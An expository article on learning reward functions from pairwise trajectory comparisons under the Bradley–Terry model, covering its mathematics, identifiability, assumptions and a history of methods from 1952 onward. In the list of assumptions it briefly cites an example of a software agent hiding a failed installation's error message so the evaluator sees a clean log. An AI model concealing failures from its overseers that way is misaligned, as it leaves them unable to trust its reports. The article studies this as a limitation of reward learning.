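# Learning rewards from trajectory comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model: assumptions and extensions

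## How trajectory comparisons become a reward function

Reward learning from trajectory comparisons is a method for training machines on tasks whose goal is hard to write down as a formula. A person, the evaluator, looks at two recorded runs of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm, the learner, fits a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the machine does so that the preferred runs tend to score higher. Another algorithm then trains the machine to maximize that reward. Roboticists have taught robots this way, and chatbot developers use a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape answers.

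*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would write that function, though most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, notes that demonstrations are difficult to collect on robots with many moving joints and that numerical ratings are harder for people to give than comparisons. However, each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so a learner needs many of them. It also needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The prevalent one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is Bradley–Terry, a 1952 formula for the chance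 that one item beats another.

### Trajectories, returns and features

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, the standard description of acting step by step. At each step the environment is in some state s, which contains everything about the present that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives a probability to every available action. Let a policy run for H steps (H is the horizon) and the states and actions along the way form a trajectory:

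τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H)

The reward function r(s,a) gives a number to each step, and the return G(τ) is the sum of those numbers along the trajectory. Because the environment is random, one policy can produce many trajectories, so the value of a policy is its average return. The best policy is the one with the highest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies r, but here it is unknown and has to be learned from trajectory comparisons.

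A plain sum weights early and late rewards equally. Many papers discount later rewards instead. Christiano and colleagues do not discount, and note that this amounts to modelling an evaluator who does not care when in a clip something happens.

With no restriction on r, the learner would have to estimate a separate number for every state-action pair. The classical theory instead assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = θ*·φ(s,a), where the feature vector φ(s,a) is a list of d measurements of a single step. The designer chooses φ in advance, and the learner estimates the weights θ*, called the reward parameter.

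Take a delivery robot with two features. The first counts progress, in street blocks covered, and the second counts near-collisions with pedestrians. Let θ* = (1, −2), so that a block of progress is worth 1 and a near-collision costs 2. Since the reward is linear in the features, so is the return. Write Φ(τ) for the trajectory features, the sum of φ(s,a) over all the steps of τ. Then

G(τ) = θ*·Φ(τ)

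and a whole delivery run shrinks to two numbers. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a designer can also skip φ and define Φ directly, for instance to treat early and late steps differently.

### From returns to choices

In its original form the Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). To apply it to trajectories, let the strength of a trajectory be the exponential of its return. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives

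P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp G(τ₁) / (exp G(τ₁) + exp G(τ₂)) = σ(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Only the gap between the two returns matters. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability where it was. With linear rewards the gap is θ*·x, where x = Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂) is the feature difference, and the model becomes

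P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(θ*·x)

Suppose the robot's first run covers three blocks with one near-collision, so Φ(τ₁) = (3, 1), and its second covers two blocks with none, so Φ(τ₂) = (2, 0). The first run's return is 3 − 2 = 1, and the second's is 2. The feature difference is x = (1, 1), which gives θ*·x = 1 − 2 = −1 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. An evaluator who follows the model therefore prefers the first run about 27% of the time and the safer second run otherwise.

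Now turn the problem around. The learner has n comparisons, each with a known feature difference x and a label y, equal to 1 if the evaluator chose τ₁ and 0 otherwise. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the recorded labels most probable, which means the θ that maximises

Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ]

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with x as the input. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) write the loss in this form, first for single actions and then for whole trajectories that start from the same state. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would represent a preference for whichever run the evaluator saw first. The objective is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower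 than the global one.

Each comparison changes the estimate by (y − σ(θ·x)) x, the prediction error times the feature difference. If the estimate starts at θ = (0, 0), where the model gives every pair even odds, and the evaluator picks the safer run, the change is −0.5 × (1, 1). This lowers the weights on progress and near-collisions equally, although the weight on progress should be +1. A single comparison isn't enough to determine which feature explains the choice or how large the weights should be, since the likelihood of that one label keeps rising as θ·x goes to minus infinity. Zhu and colleagues keep the weights from growing without limit by searching only among parameters of length at most some bound B.

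### What unlimited choices reveal

More data cures some of this. Imagine that the evaluator judges every possible pair of trajectories so many times that the learner knows each choice probability exactly. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse, and the learner can read the gap in returns straight off the probability p:

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = log( p / (1 − p) )

In the robot example, log(0.27/0.73) is about −1, which is the true gap. The learner can now pick any reference trajectory, set its return to zero and calculate the returns of all the others. The choice probabilities therefore determine the return function up to an additive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the underlying result, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates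 it in this compact form. The constant shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The log-odds can also be tested for consistency with the model. Under the model, the log-odds of τ₁ over τ₂, τ₂ over τ₃ and τ₃ over τ₁ must sum to zero, because each trajectory's return is added once and subtracted once. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the criterion that log-odds exactly fit some Bradley–Terry reward if and only if they sum to zero around every such cycle.

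Even knowing the return of every trajectory doesn't determine the reward of every step. Suppose the robot gains an extra point each time it enters a certain alley and loses a point each time it leaves. Any run that starts and ends outside the alley keeps its old return, so comparing such runs cannot reveal the change. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds ψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where ψ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along the trajectory, except for those at its two ends. Skalse and colleagues study discounted runs that never end, where the term at the far end shrinks to zero. They prove that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping where ψ has the same value at every starting state. The other is any change to the reward on transitions that no run can reach.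 Neither affects which policy is best in the environment where the learner got its data, but the second can matter a great deal if someone uses the reward in a new environment where those transitions occur.

Comparing fragments of trajectories narrows the possible rewards further. Skalse and colleagues find that if the evaluator can compare fragments of any length, including a single transition against an empty fragment, the comparisons determine every reward except those of impossible transitions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, however, the clips last one to two seconds and the model compares segments with equal numbers of steps, so adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any comparison. Because the data don't determine this constant, they normalize the learned reward to have mean zero. This is harmless as long as all runs have the same length, but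 where a run can end early, a bonus per step would favour a robot that prolongs the run.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator who makes mistakes teaches the learner more than one who never does. A flawless evaluator always picks the run with the higher return, so the choices reveal only the order of the returns. The order is not always enough to choose a policy. Suppose three runs rank τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ from worst to best, and the robot must choose between a policy that always yields τ₂ and one that yields τ₁ or τ₃ with equal probability. If the returns are 1, 2 and 2.5, the first policy has the higher expected return, 2 against 1.75. If they are 1, 2 and 5, the second does, 3 against 2. Bradley–Terry errors become rarer at a known rate as the gap between two returns grows, so the learner can infer the sizes of the returns from how often the errors occur. Skalse and colleagues stress that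 this depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise, and most other kinds of error would not give the same information.

### What the comparisons leave open

Evaluators don't compare every pair of trajectories. If an evaluator repeatedly compares only the two robot runs above, the learner finds out only that θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. The table below gives three values of θ that satisfy this equation, with the probability under each that the first run in a pair is preferred. The runs in the second pair differ by one block of progress and have the same number of near-collisions.

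| Reward parameter | Pair with x = (1, 1) | Pair with x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| (0, −1) | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| (−3, 2) | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The first pair can't distinguish the three reward functions, however many answers the evaluator gives. Yet a robot trained on the last one would seek out near-collisions and avoid making progress. Adding the second pair fixes θ₁ = 1, and θ₂ = −2 follows.

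The comparison covariance Σ, the average of x xᵀ over the data, shows which directions the comparisons cover. For a direction v, vᵀΣv is the average squared size of the feature differences along v. With only the first pair, it is zero along (1, −1), the direction of the line on which the three parameters lie. In *The Missing Coefficients*, a study of how to tailor generative models to one user's choices, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that choices carry no direct information about the weights in any direction orthogonal to all the compared differences, such as this one. They conclude that the number of comparisons alone does not determine how uncertain the learner should be.

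Comparisons may fail to determine the reward weights along some direction, but this does no harm if the candidate behaviours' features do not differ along it. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so no number of comparisons can determine the first weight. But the choice between the actions never depends on that weight, because both have the same first feature.

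Features also save the evaluator a lot of work. Without them, each trajectory's return must be estimated separately, and the comparisons must connect the trajectories. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Otherwise one group of items never loses to the rest, and the likelihood keeps growing as the estimated gap between the groups widens. With shared features, a comparison of two deliveries on Monday helps predict the result for two others on Friday, even if no chain of comparisons joins them.

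People differ in how consistently they choose the trajectory with the higher return. A temperature T > 0 accounts for this by changing the model to σ(θ*·x / T). In the robot example, T = 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing the faster run from 0.27 to 0.12, and T = 2 raises it to 0.38. Doubling both θ* and T leaves every probability unchanged, so choices can determine only the ratio θ*/T. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which folds it into θ*. Shen and colleagues instead require non-negative weights that sum to one, and estimate the temperature separately. The convention does not affect which policy is picked, because multiplying all returns by a positive number preserves their order and the order of their averages.

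An evaluator's reliability matters more when several people compare trajectories. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a separate trust parameter and proves that, if the comparisons connect all the trajectories, the data determine returns up to a shift and a non-zero scale factor, which can be negative. A contrarian with one reward function makes the same choices as an honest evaluator with the opposite one, so identifying who is honest requires information from outside the data.

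Zhu and colleagues also adopt the convention that the weights sum to zero. This suits the case in which every item has its own indicator feature, because raising all the weights by the same amount then changes no comparison. In the robot example, the true weights sum to −1, so forcing the sum to zero would wrongly make the model predict even odds for the pair with x = (1, 1).

### The assumptions

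The classical results rest on six assumptions, numbered here for later use.

1. The learner records the true states. A dialogue system breaks this when its logs hold the user's words but not the user's goal, one of the hidden human factors that Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, use to motivate their work.
2. The evaluator judges those same states. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent breaks this by hiding the error message from a failed installation, so that the evaluator sees a clean log.
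3. The features are known, and the reward is linear in them and adds up over steps. The robot's reward breaks this if a second near-collision is far worse than the first, or if passengers care about a smooth ride and no feature measures it.
4. The labels are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model with a single temperature. An evaluator who sometimes answers without looking breaks this, which is why Christiano and colleagues build a 10% chance of a random answer into their model.
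5. Features and parameters are bounded: no φ(s,a) is longer than L and θ* is no longer than B. A rule that some event is infinitely bad breaks this, because choices about it become certain and stop measuring anything.
6. The data have coverage, meaning that the comparisons span the features that a good policy visits. A set of runs in which progress and near-collisions always rise and fall together breaks this.

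Recovering returns from exact choice probabilities uses assumptions 1, 2 and 4 and unlimited answers on every pair, but no features. Assumption 3 reduces the unknowns to d weights, so a limited set of pairs can stand in for all of them. Assumptions 5 and 6 matter when the number of comparisons n is finite, because the error bounds proved in 2023 grow when returns can lie far apart or when the data contain little information about a direction that matters. Assumption 5 limits the gap θ*·x to at most 2HLB, which keeps every choice probability away from 0 and 1, though the margin may be small when the horizon is long.

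Assumptions 1 and 2 can fail separately. The agent that hides its error message may have a complete record of what it did while the evaluator has only the log, and a user can know exactly what they wanted from a conversation while the system has to guess. In both cases, whoever lacks the state must replace it with a belief, a probability distribution over possible states.

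## From ranking experiments to robots and games, 1952 to 2017

In a 1952 paper in Biometrika, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied incomplete block designs, which are experiments where each block, such as one sitting with one taster, contains only some of the items under test. The smallest useful block holds two items, and the taster picks the better one. The statistician then has to combine many such choices into a single ranking that also covers pairs no taster compared.

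In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one item beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each item's score is the logarithm of its strength, the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores, and the logistic function converts those log-odds back into a probability. Christiano and colleagues liken these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

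Tasters can try the same few items repeatedly, so a statistician can estimate a separate score for each item. A robot rarely produces exactly the same trajectory twice, so researchers applying the Bradley–Terry model to behaviour had to let trajectories share parameters. They disagreed about what those parameters should describe.

### Policies, actions or utilities

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) groups algorithms by whether they learn a policy, a model of preferences over actions, or a utility function, which gives each trajectory a number.

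Some methods learn a policy directly, without learning a reward. In 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues kept a probability distribution over policies, and raised the probability of a policy if its runs resembled the preferred trajectory more than the rejected one. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define when states have many dimensions. Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided distances by counting how often one policy's runs were preferred to another's. But as Wirth and colleagues point out, every new pair of policies then needs new comparisons, because the old ones can't be reused.

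Fürnkranz (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked with preferences over actions. In each sampled state, the program tries every available action, follows the current policy from there, and compares the resulting trajectories. It then trains a classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state, and the next policy takes the action with the most votes. This makes it easy to choose an action, but single actions are hard for a person to judge. To say whether a robot should turn left or right, a person needs to know what will happen afterwards, whereas someone comparing two finished runs can just look at the outcomes.

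A utility function can score new trajectories without further questions to the evaluator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. The most common version in the survey is linear in trajectory features, the θ·Φ(τ) of the classical theory. It suits theorists because the same θ determines both the evaluator's choices and the value of a policy. A policy's average return is the dot product of θ and its average trajectory features, so a bound on the error in θ gives a bound on the error in value. Estimating θ is a regression on feature differences, a problem statisticians already knew a good deal about. Bıyık and colleagues add that linearity keeps Bayesian learning tractable. From 2019 on, theorists used this setting to prove guarantees on regret, the value a learner loses while it is learning.

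Bradley–Terry was still one of several ways to connect utilities to choices. Wirth and colleagues also list a hinge loss, borrowed from support vector machines, which penalizes any pair whose utilities don't differ by a set margin in the right direction. Another option replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, which follows if the evaluator perceives each utility with a normally distributed error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, the same choice rule gives exactly the logistic curve.

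### Choosing which drives to compare

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the linear model to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. People can more easily show a car how they drive than how they want it to drive. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), has a chapter with the same title as the paper and sets out the method in full.

The simulated world has two cars. The evaluator watches two short animations that start from the same positions, with the second car making the same moves in both, and picks the one in which the first car drives better. Five hand-written features measure how near the first car is to the edge of the road, how well it stays in its lane, the squared difference between its speed and the speed limit, how well its heading lines up with the road, and how close it comes to the second car. The last feature, for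 collisions, is a bell curve that is longer in the second car's direction of travel than across it.

The learner starts with a uniform distribution over weight vectors θ of length at most 1. After each answer, it multiplies the density at every θ by the probability of that answer under θ, which is σ(θ·x) if the evaluator chose τ₁ and σ(−θ·x) otherwise. Weight vectors under which the answer was very unlikely lose most of their density. The volume that an answer removes is the total probability lost in this step, before the learner rescales the density to integrate to one.

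The learner chooses as its next query the pair of trajectories that guarantees the largest removal of volume whichever way the evaluator answers. In the delivery robot example, suppose the learner has narrowed θ down to three equally likely candidates, (1, −2), (0, −1) and (−3, 2). (Two of these vectors are longer than 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) For three possible queries, the table shows the share of the volume each answer would remove. The last column shows the mutual information between the answer and θ, a different score that came into use later.

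| Feature difference x | Removed if first run wins | Removed if second run wins | Smaller of the two | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal sensibly ranks (1, 0) above (1, 1), because all three candidates make the same prediction about (1, 1). If the evaluator then prefers the run with more progress, the probability of (−3, 2) drops from a third to about 4%. But volume removal gives its best score to the bottom row, where the two runs have identical features and each answer has probability 1/2 under every θ. Bıyık and colleagues report that later work found the volume-removal problem ill-posed, tending to offer people trajectories that were too similar, and proposed mutual information instead. Mutual information is the learner's uncertainty about the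 answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. The bottom row scores zero on this measure, because knowing θ doesn't help predict the answer.

The learner searches for each query over the continuous controls of both cars, so it builds its trajectories from scratch instead of picking them from a list. It represents its belief by random samples of θ, which are efficient to draw because the belief's density is log-concave and so has a single peak. Sadigh proves that, leaving aside errors from the sampling and the search, choosing queries greedily removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy could remove, provided the greedy learner may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% of that volume takes about three times as many. However, the guarantee is only about volume, and a query that compares two identical trajectories can remove volume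 without teaching the learner anything about θ.

In simulation, the evaluator was a program with a hidden θ*. The measure of success was the average cosine of the angle between θ* and the weights in the learner's belief, which is 0 at the start and 1 for a perfect match. After 200 queries, the belief had gathered close to the true weights. Over 2,000 paired measurements, the method did better than a learner that chose its scenarios at random (t = 122.4) and one that searched a fixed list of queries (t = 35.4), with p < 0.0001 in both cases. Sadigh also let the learners pick feature differences freely, without having to find trajectories that produce them. Active choice still helped, but continuous search no longer did better than searching the fixed list. Building queries from scratch is therefore useful mainly because few feature differences correspond to drives that a car can physically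 carry out.

In a user study, each participant answered ten queries, with the method starting from a belief about the weights that Sadigh had prepared in advance. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on the learned weights and on slightly and heavily altered weights, and they preferred the learned version. However, most of them ended up with nearly the same weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator, so the study does not establish that the method can adapt to one person's taste.

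This work keeps assumptions 1 to 4. The simulator exposes every state to both the learner and the evaluator, the reward is linear in known features, and the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The limit on the length of θ supplies half of assumption 5. With the temperature fixed, this limit excludes very consistent evaluators, although Sadigh argues that it is not restrictive. Because the learner picks its own comparisons, assumption 6, coverage, no longer depends on what data it happens to receive.

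### Neural rewards for simulated robots and Atari games

An engineer can write down five features of driving, but doing the same for the pixels of a video game is much harder. Christiano and colleagues instead replaced θ·φ(s,a) with a neural network that takes in raw observations and outputs a reward. For simulated robots, the network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and for Atari games it was a convolutional network that took the last four frames of the screen as input.

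Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts and trains on the rewards the network currently predicts. The second takes pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends each pair to the evaluator, who can choose one clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The third refits the network to all the answers, counting a tie as half a win for each clip.

Earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Because the clips were cut from the middle of runs, the two being compared usually started from different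 states. Wirth and colleagues thought no existing algorithm could handle this case, because the evaluator may be reacting to the starting state and not to the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by telling evaluators to ignore how the agent got there and judge only what happens in the clip.

People also misclick. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a slip on an obvious pair lowers the log-likelihood roughly in proportion to the gap in returns, so one careless answer can distort the whole reward. Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance of a random answer, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, where z is the gap in predicted returns. This keeps the probability between 5% and 95%, so a single slip can lower the log-likelihood by at most log 20, about 3.

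They trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the evaluator's answers. The average of their outputs served as the reward. To pick queries, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the evaluator those on which the networks disagreed most.

The team tested the method on standard tasks, hiding the true reward from the learner, but modified the tasks first. The robotics tasks penalized large joint torques, which are not visible in a video, so the team removed the penalty. It also blanked out the score on the Atari screen. Finally, it stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the learner could have inferred from the ending that falling is bad.

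On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a synthetic evaluator, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the results were slightly better than with the true reward. Labels from people ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task asked for an upright posture, which was a helpful hint.

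The Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 labels for each of seven games. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never did as well on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. On Qbert, where short clips are confusing, the learner with human labels failed to clear the first level. On the racing game Enduro, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people gave credit for nearly overtaking a car, while the game's score counts only completed passes. Giving 5,000 labels took about five hours, which the team priced at $36, compared with $25 for computing.

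Some of the behaviours had no existing reward function. Members of the team used 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. When the evaluator answered questions only at the beginning of training, the policy later reached situations that the answers didn't cover, where the learned reward was inaccurate. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Choosing queries by disagreement was less clearly useful, and did worse than random choice on some tasks.

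This work drops the most important part of assumption 3, that the reward is linear in features known in advance, though the reward still adds up over steps. The likelihood is also no longer concave in the parameters, so the classical theorems don't apply, and learning the features adds other difficulties. Assumption 1 holds only in the sense that the network treats its observations as states, and assumption 2 holds because the team removed from the tasks what the evaluators couldn't see. The work keeps the Bradley–Terry model of assumption 4, with the 10% allowance, but the synthetic evaluator violates it by never making errors. Regularization and rescaling of the network's output replace the bounds of assumption 5. For coverage, the method relies on asking questions throughout training.

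### Active queries on recorded data

Both 2017 methods need a simulator or a robot that can try actions freely. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) instead took both the queries and the policy's training data from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method shows an evaluator pairs of recorded clips, fits a neural network reward function to the evaluator's choices, uses it to label every recorded step with a reward, and trains a policy on that data without acting in the environment.

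Shin and colleagues first checked whether the standard datasets were suitable for testing such a method, and many were not. On one dataset of a hopping robot, training with the same constant reward at every step scored 1,193, against 1,152 with the true reward. Many offline algorithms partly copy the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can make up for a meaningless reward. They kept five datasets on which trivial rewards reduced performance by at least about a fifth. The scores below are averages of three runs with synthetic labels, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

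| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but in their own figures random queries did better on merging traffic. They also tried dropout, which needs less compute than an ensemble and gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. Dropout combined with mutual information did worse than random queries on all five tasks. An active learner that estimates its own uncertainty poorly can do worse than one that chooses queries at random.

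The method can learn the behaviour that the evaluator wants even if the archive doesn't contain it. It learned a policy that balanced a pole on a simulated cart for 111 of 200 steps, using recordings of random control in which the pole stayed up for 23 steps on average. In a pilot study, all six participants taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full lap.

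Representing uncertainty with an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every network has to be trained separately. The driving study's belief over reward weights took less computation and was more principled, but it covered only five weights. A neural reward with two layers of 64 units and 17 inputs has about 5,400 parameters, and a Gaussian belief over them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train the network briefly on a few labelled pairs, record how its parameters change, and keep the 200 directions that account for most of the change. They then represent the belief in those 200 dimensions, which reduces the covariance matrix to 40,000 entries.

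After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. This kind of filter is commonly used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here, the network's parameters take the place of the object, and the evaluator's choice is the measurement. The filter approximates the Bradley–Terry probability with a linear function around the current estimate, which keeps the belief Gaussian. The learner draws 100 networks from the belief, uses them to calculate the mutual information of each candidate query, and asks the query with the highest value. Each filter update uses only the newest answer, whereas the ensemble retrains on all the answers so far.

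With 60 queries on each of 12 simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's method predicted held-out choices as well as or better than four other methods. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest of the four. Of the rules they tried for choosing queries, only mutual information matched or beat random selection for all five methods.

The policy results were less impressive, since all the active methods led to similar policies, which performed as well as or slightly worse than those trained on the true reward. The tasks come from the same benchmark collection in which Shin and colleagues found that even a constant reward often works, so similar policies are weak evidence that the learned rewards are equally good. Most of the labels were also synthetic draws from a Bradley–Terry model, which makes assumption 4 true by construction. When Zhou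 and Biyik used answers from crowd workers with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik had designed their Gaussian belief, which has only one peak, for a single evaluator.

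## First guarantees for learning by interaction, 2019 to 2021

Sadigh, Christiano and their colleagues tried to keep the number of questions low, and bad runs did no harm because they happened in a simulator. When a robot practises next to real people, or a doctor adjusts a treatment from one patient to the next, every poor run does some harm. The learner has to keep that harm as small as possible while it is still learning what the evaluator wants. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for trajectory comparisons. They were considering settings where trying out a policy is as burdensome as asking for a preference.

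### Two policies and one bit

Learning proceeds in rounds. In round t the learner picks two policies, π¹ₜ and π²ₜ, runs each for H steps and shows the evaluator both trajectories. The evaluator's choice, a single bit, is all the learner finds out about the reward. Write V(π) for the value of a policy and π* for the best policy. The cumulative regret after T rounds is

R_T = ½ Σ [ (V(π*) − V(π¹ₜ)) + (V(π*) − V(π²ₜ)) ]

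with the sum running over rounds 1 to T. (Novoseller and colleagues leave out the ½.) Suppose the delivery robot's best policy is a cautious one whose runs are worth 2, while a hurried policy produces runs worth 1. A learner that compares the two in every round loses 0.5 per round, or 50 over 100 rounds, however sure it has become about which is better. To do well it has to stop running the hurried policy, so both of its policies must approach π*. The usual goal is regret that grows like √T. The average loss per round then shrinks like 1/√T, and four times as many rounds halve it.

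Learners that see numerical returns can also reach √T regret, but the standard proof for them relies on observing the return of each run. If a learner doesn't know whether a run will be good, running it may add regret, but the observed return removes some of the uncertainty about that run. A learner that sees only comparisons incurs regret for both runs and learns only about their difference. For example, if both policies hurry, then Φ(τ₁) = Φ(τ₂) = (3, 1) and x = (0, 0). The round adds a full point of regret, and the two possible answers are equally likely. Novoseller and colleagues found that they could not carry over the usual proofs for this reason.

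Each comparison gives only one bit of feedback on H steps, so the learner must also work out which steps deserve the credit. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action from observed rewards, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that comparisons allow no unbiased estimate of these values, because adding a constant to all rewards changes no preference. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) warn in *Dueling RL* against treating each pair of trajectories as a single option whose payoff is the chance that the first one wins. The learner would end up pairing the best trajectory with the worst, since that is the surest win. Half of its runs would then be as bad as possible, and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

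Regret can also be defined by how far π*'s chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds one half. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree up to constant factors, but their proof applies the logistic function to the average returns of the two policies. An evaluator compares two individual runs, and in a random environment the policy with the higher average return can lose most of these comparisons. Suppose one policy always returns 2, and another returns 5 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise. The second has the higher value, 2.2, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins with probability 0.3σ(3) + 0.7σ(−1) ≈ 0.47, so it loses more than half of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues show that even with a flawless evaluator, three policies can form a cycle in which each one usually loses to the next.

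This conflict disappears if the probability of a win is linear in the gap in returns, because averaging a linear function's outputs gives the same result as applying the function to the average input. The first regret proof made this assumption.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues give every state-action pair its own feature, so φ(s,a) is a list of zeros with a single 1. The trajectory features Φ(τ) count how often τ visits each pair, and θ* lists the reward of each pair. The number of features d is |S||A|, the number of states times the number of actions. Any reward that adds up over steps fits this form, so the designer can't choose the wrong features. However, the learner gives up generalization, because a comparison carries no direct information about pairs that neither trajectory visited.

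The algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, maintains two probability distributions. One is over the dynamics and summarizes, for each state-action pair, which states have followed it so far. The other is a Gaussian over θ. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and one θ, and compute the policy that would be best if both draws were true.
2. Do the same with fresh draws to get a second policy.
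3. Run both policies and ask the evaluator which trajectory is better.
4. Update both distributions.

While the distributions are wide, the draws differ a lot, so the learner tries a variety of policies without needing a separate rule for exploration. As the distributions narrow, the two policies converge.

The update for the dynamics only requires counting transitions, since the learner sees every state. The update for the reward is a linear regression. With y equal to 1 if the evaluator chose τ₁ and 0 otherwise,

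M = λI + Σ x xᵀ  and  θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ (y − ½) x

where I is the identity matrix, the sums run over past comparisons and λ ≥ 1 pulls the estimate towards zero. Apart from the λI term, M is the comparison covariance multiplied by the number of comparisons. The learner draws its next two reward vectors from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, where β is a width that grows slowly with the number of rounds.

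In the two-feature delivery robot example, let λ = 1 and suppose the evaluator has answered one question, with x = (1, 1), by choosing the second run. Then θ̂ = (−1/6, −1/6), and the variance of the next draws along (1, 1) is a third of their variance along (1, −1). The two new reward vectors will tend to disagree most along (1, −1), the direction about which the first comparison gave no information. If that disagreement affects which policy looks best, the next comparison will give information about that direction.

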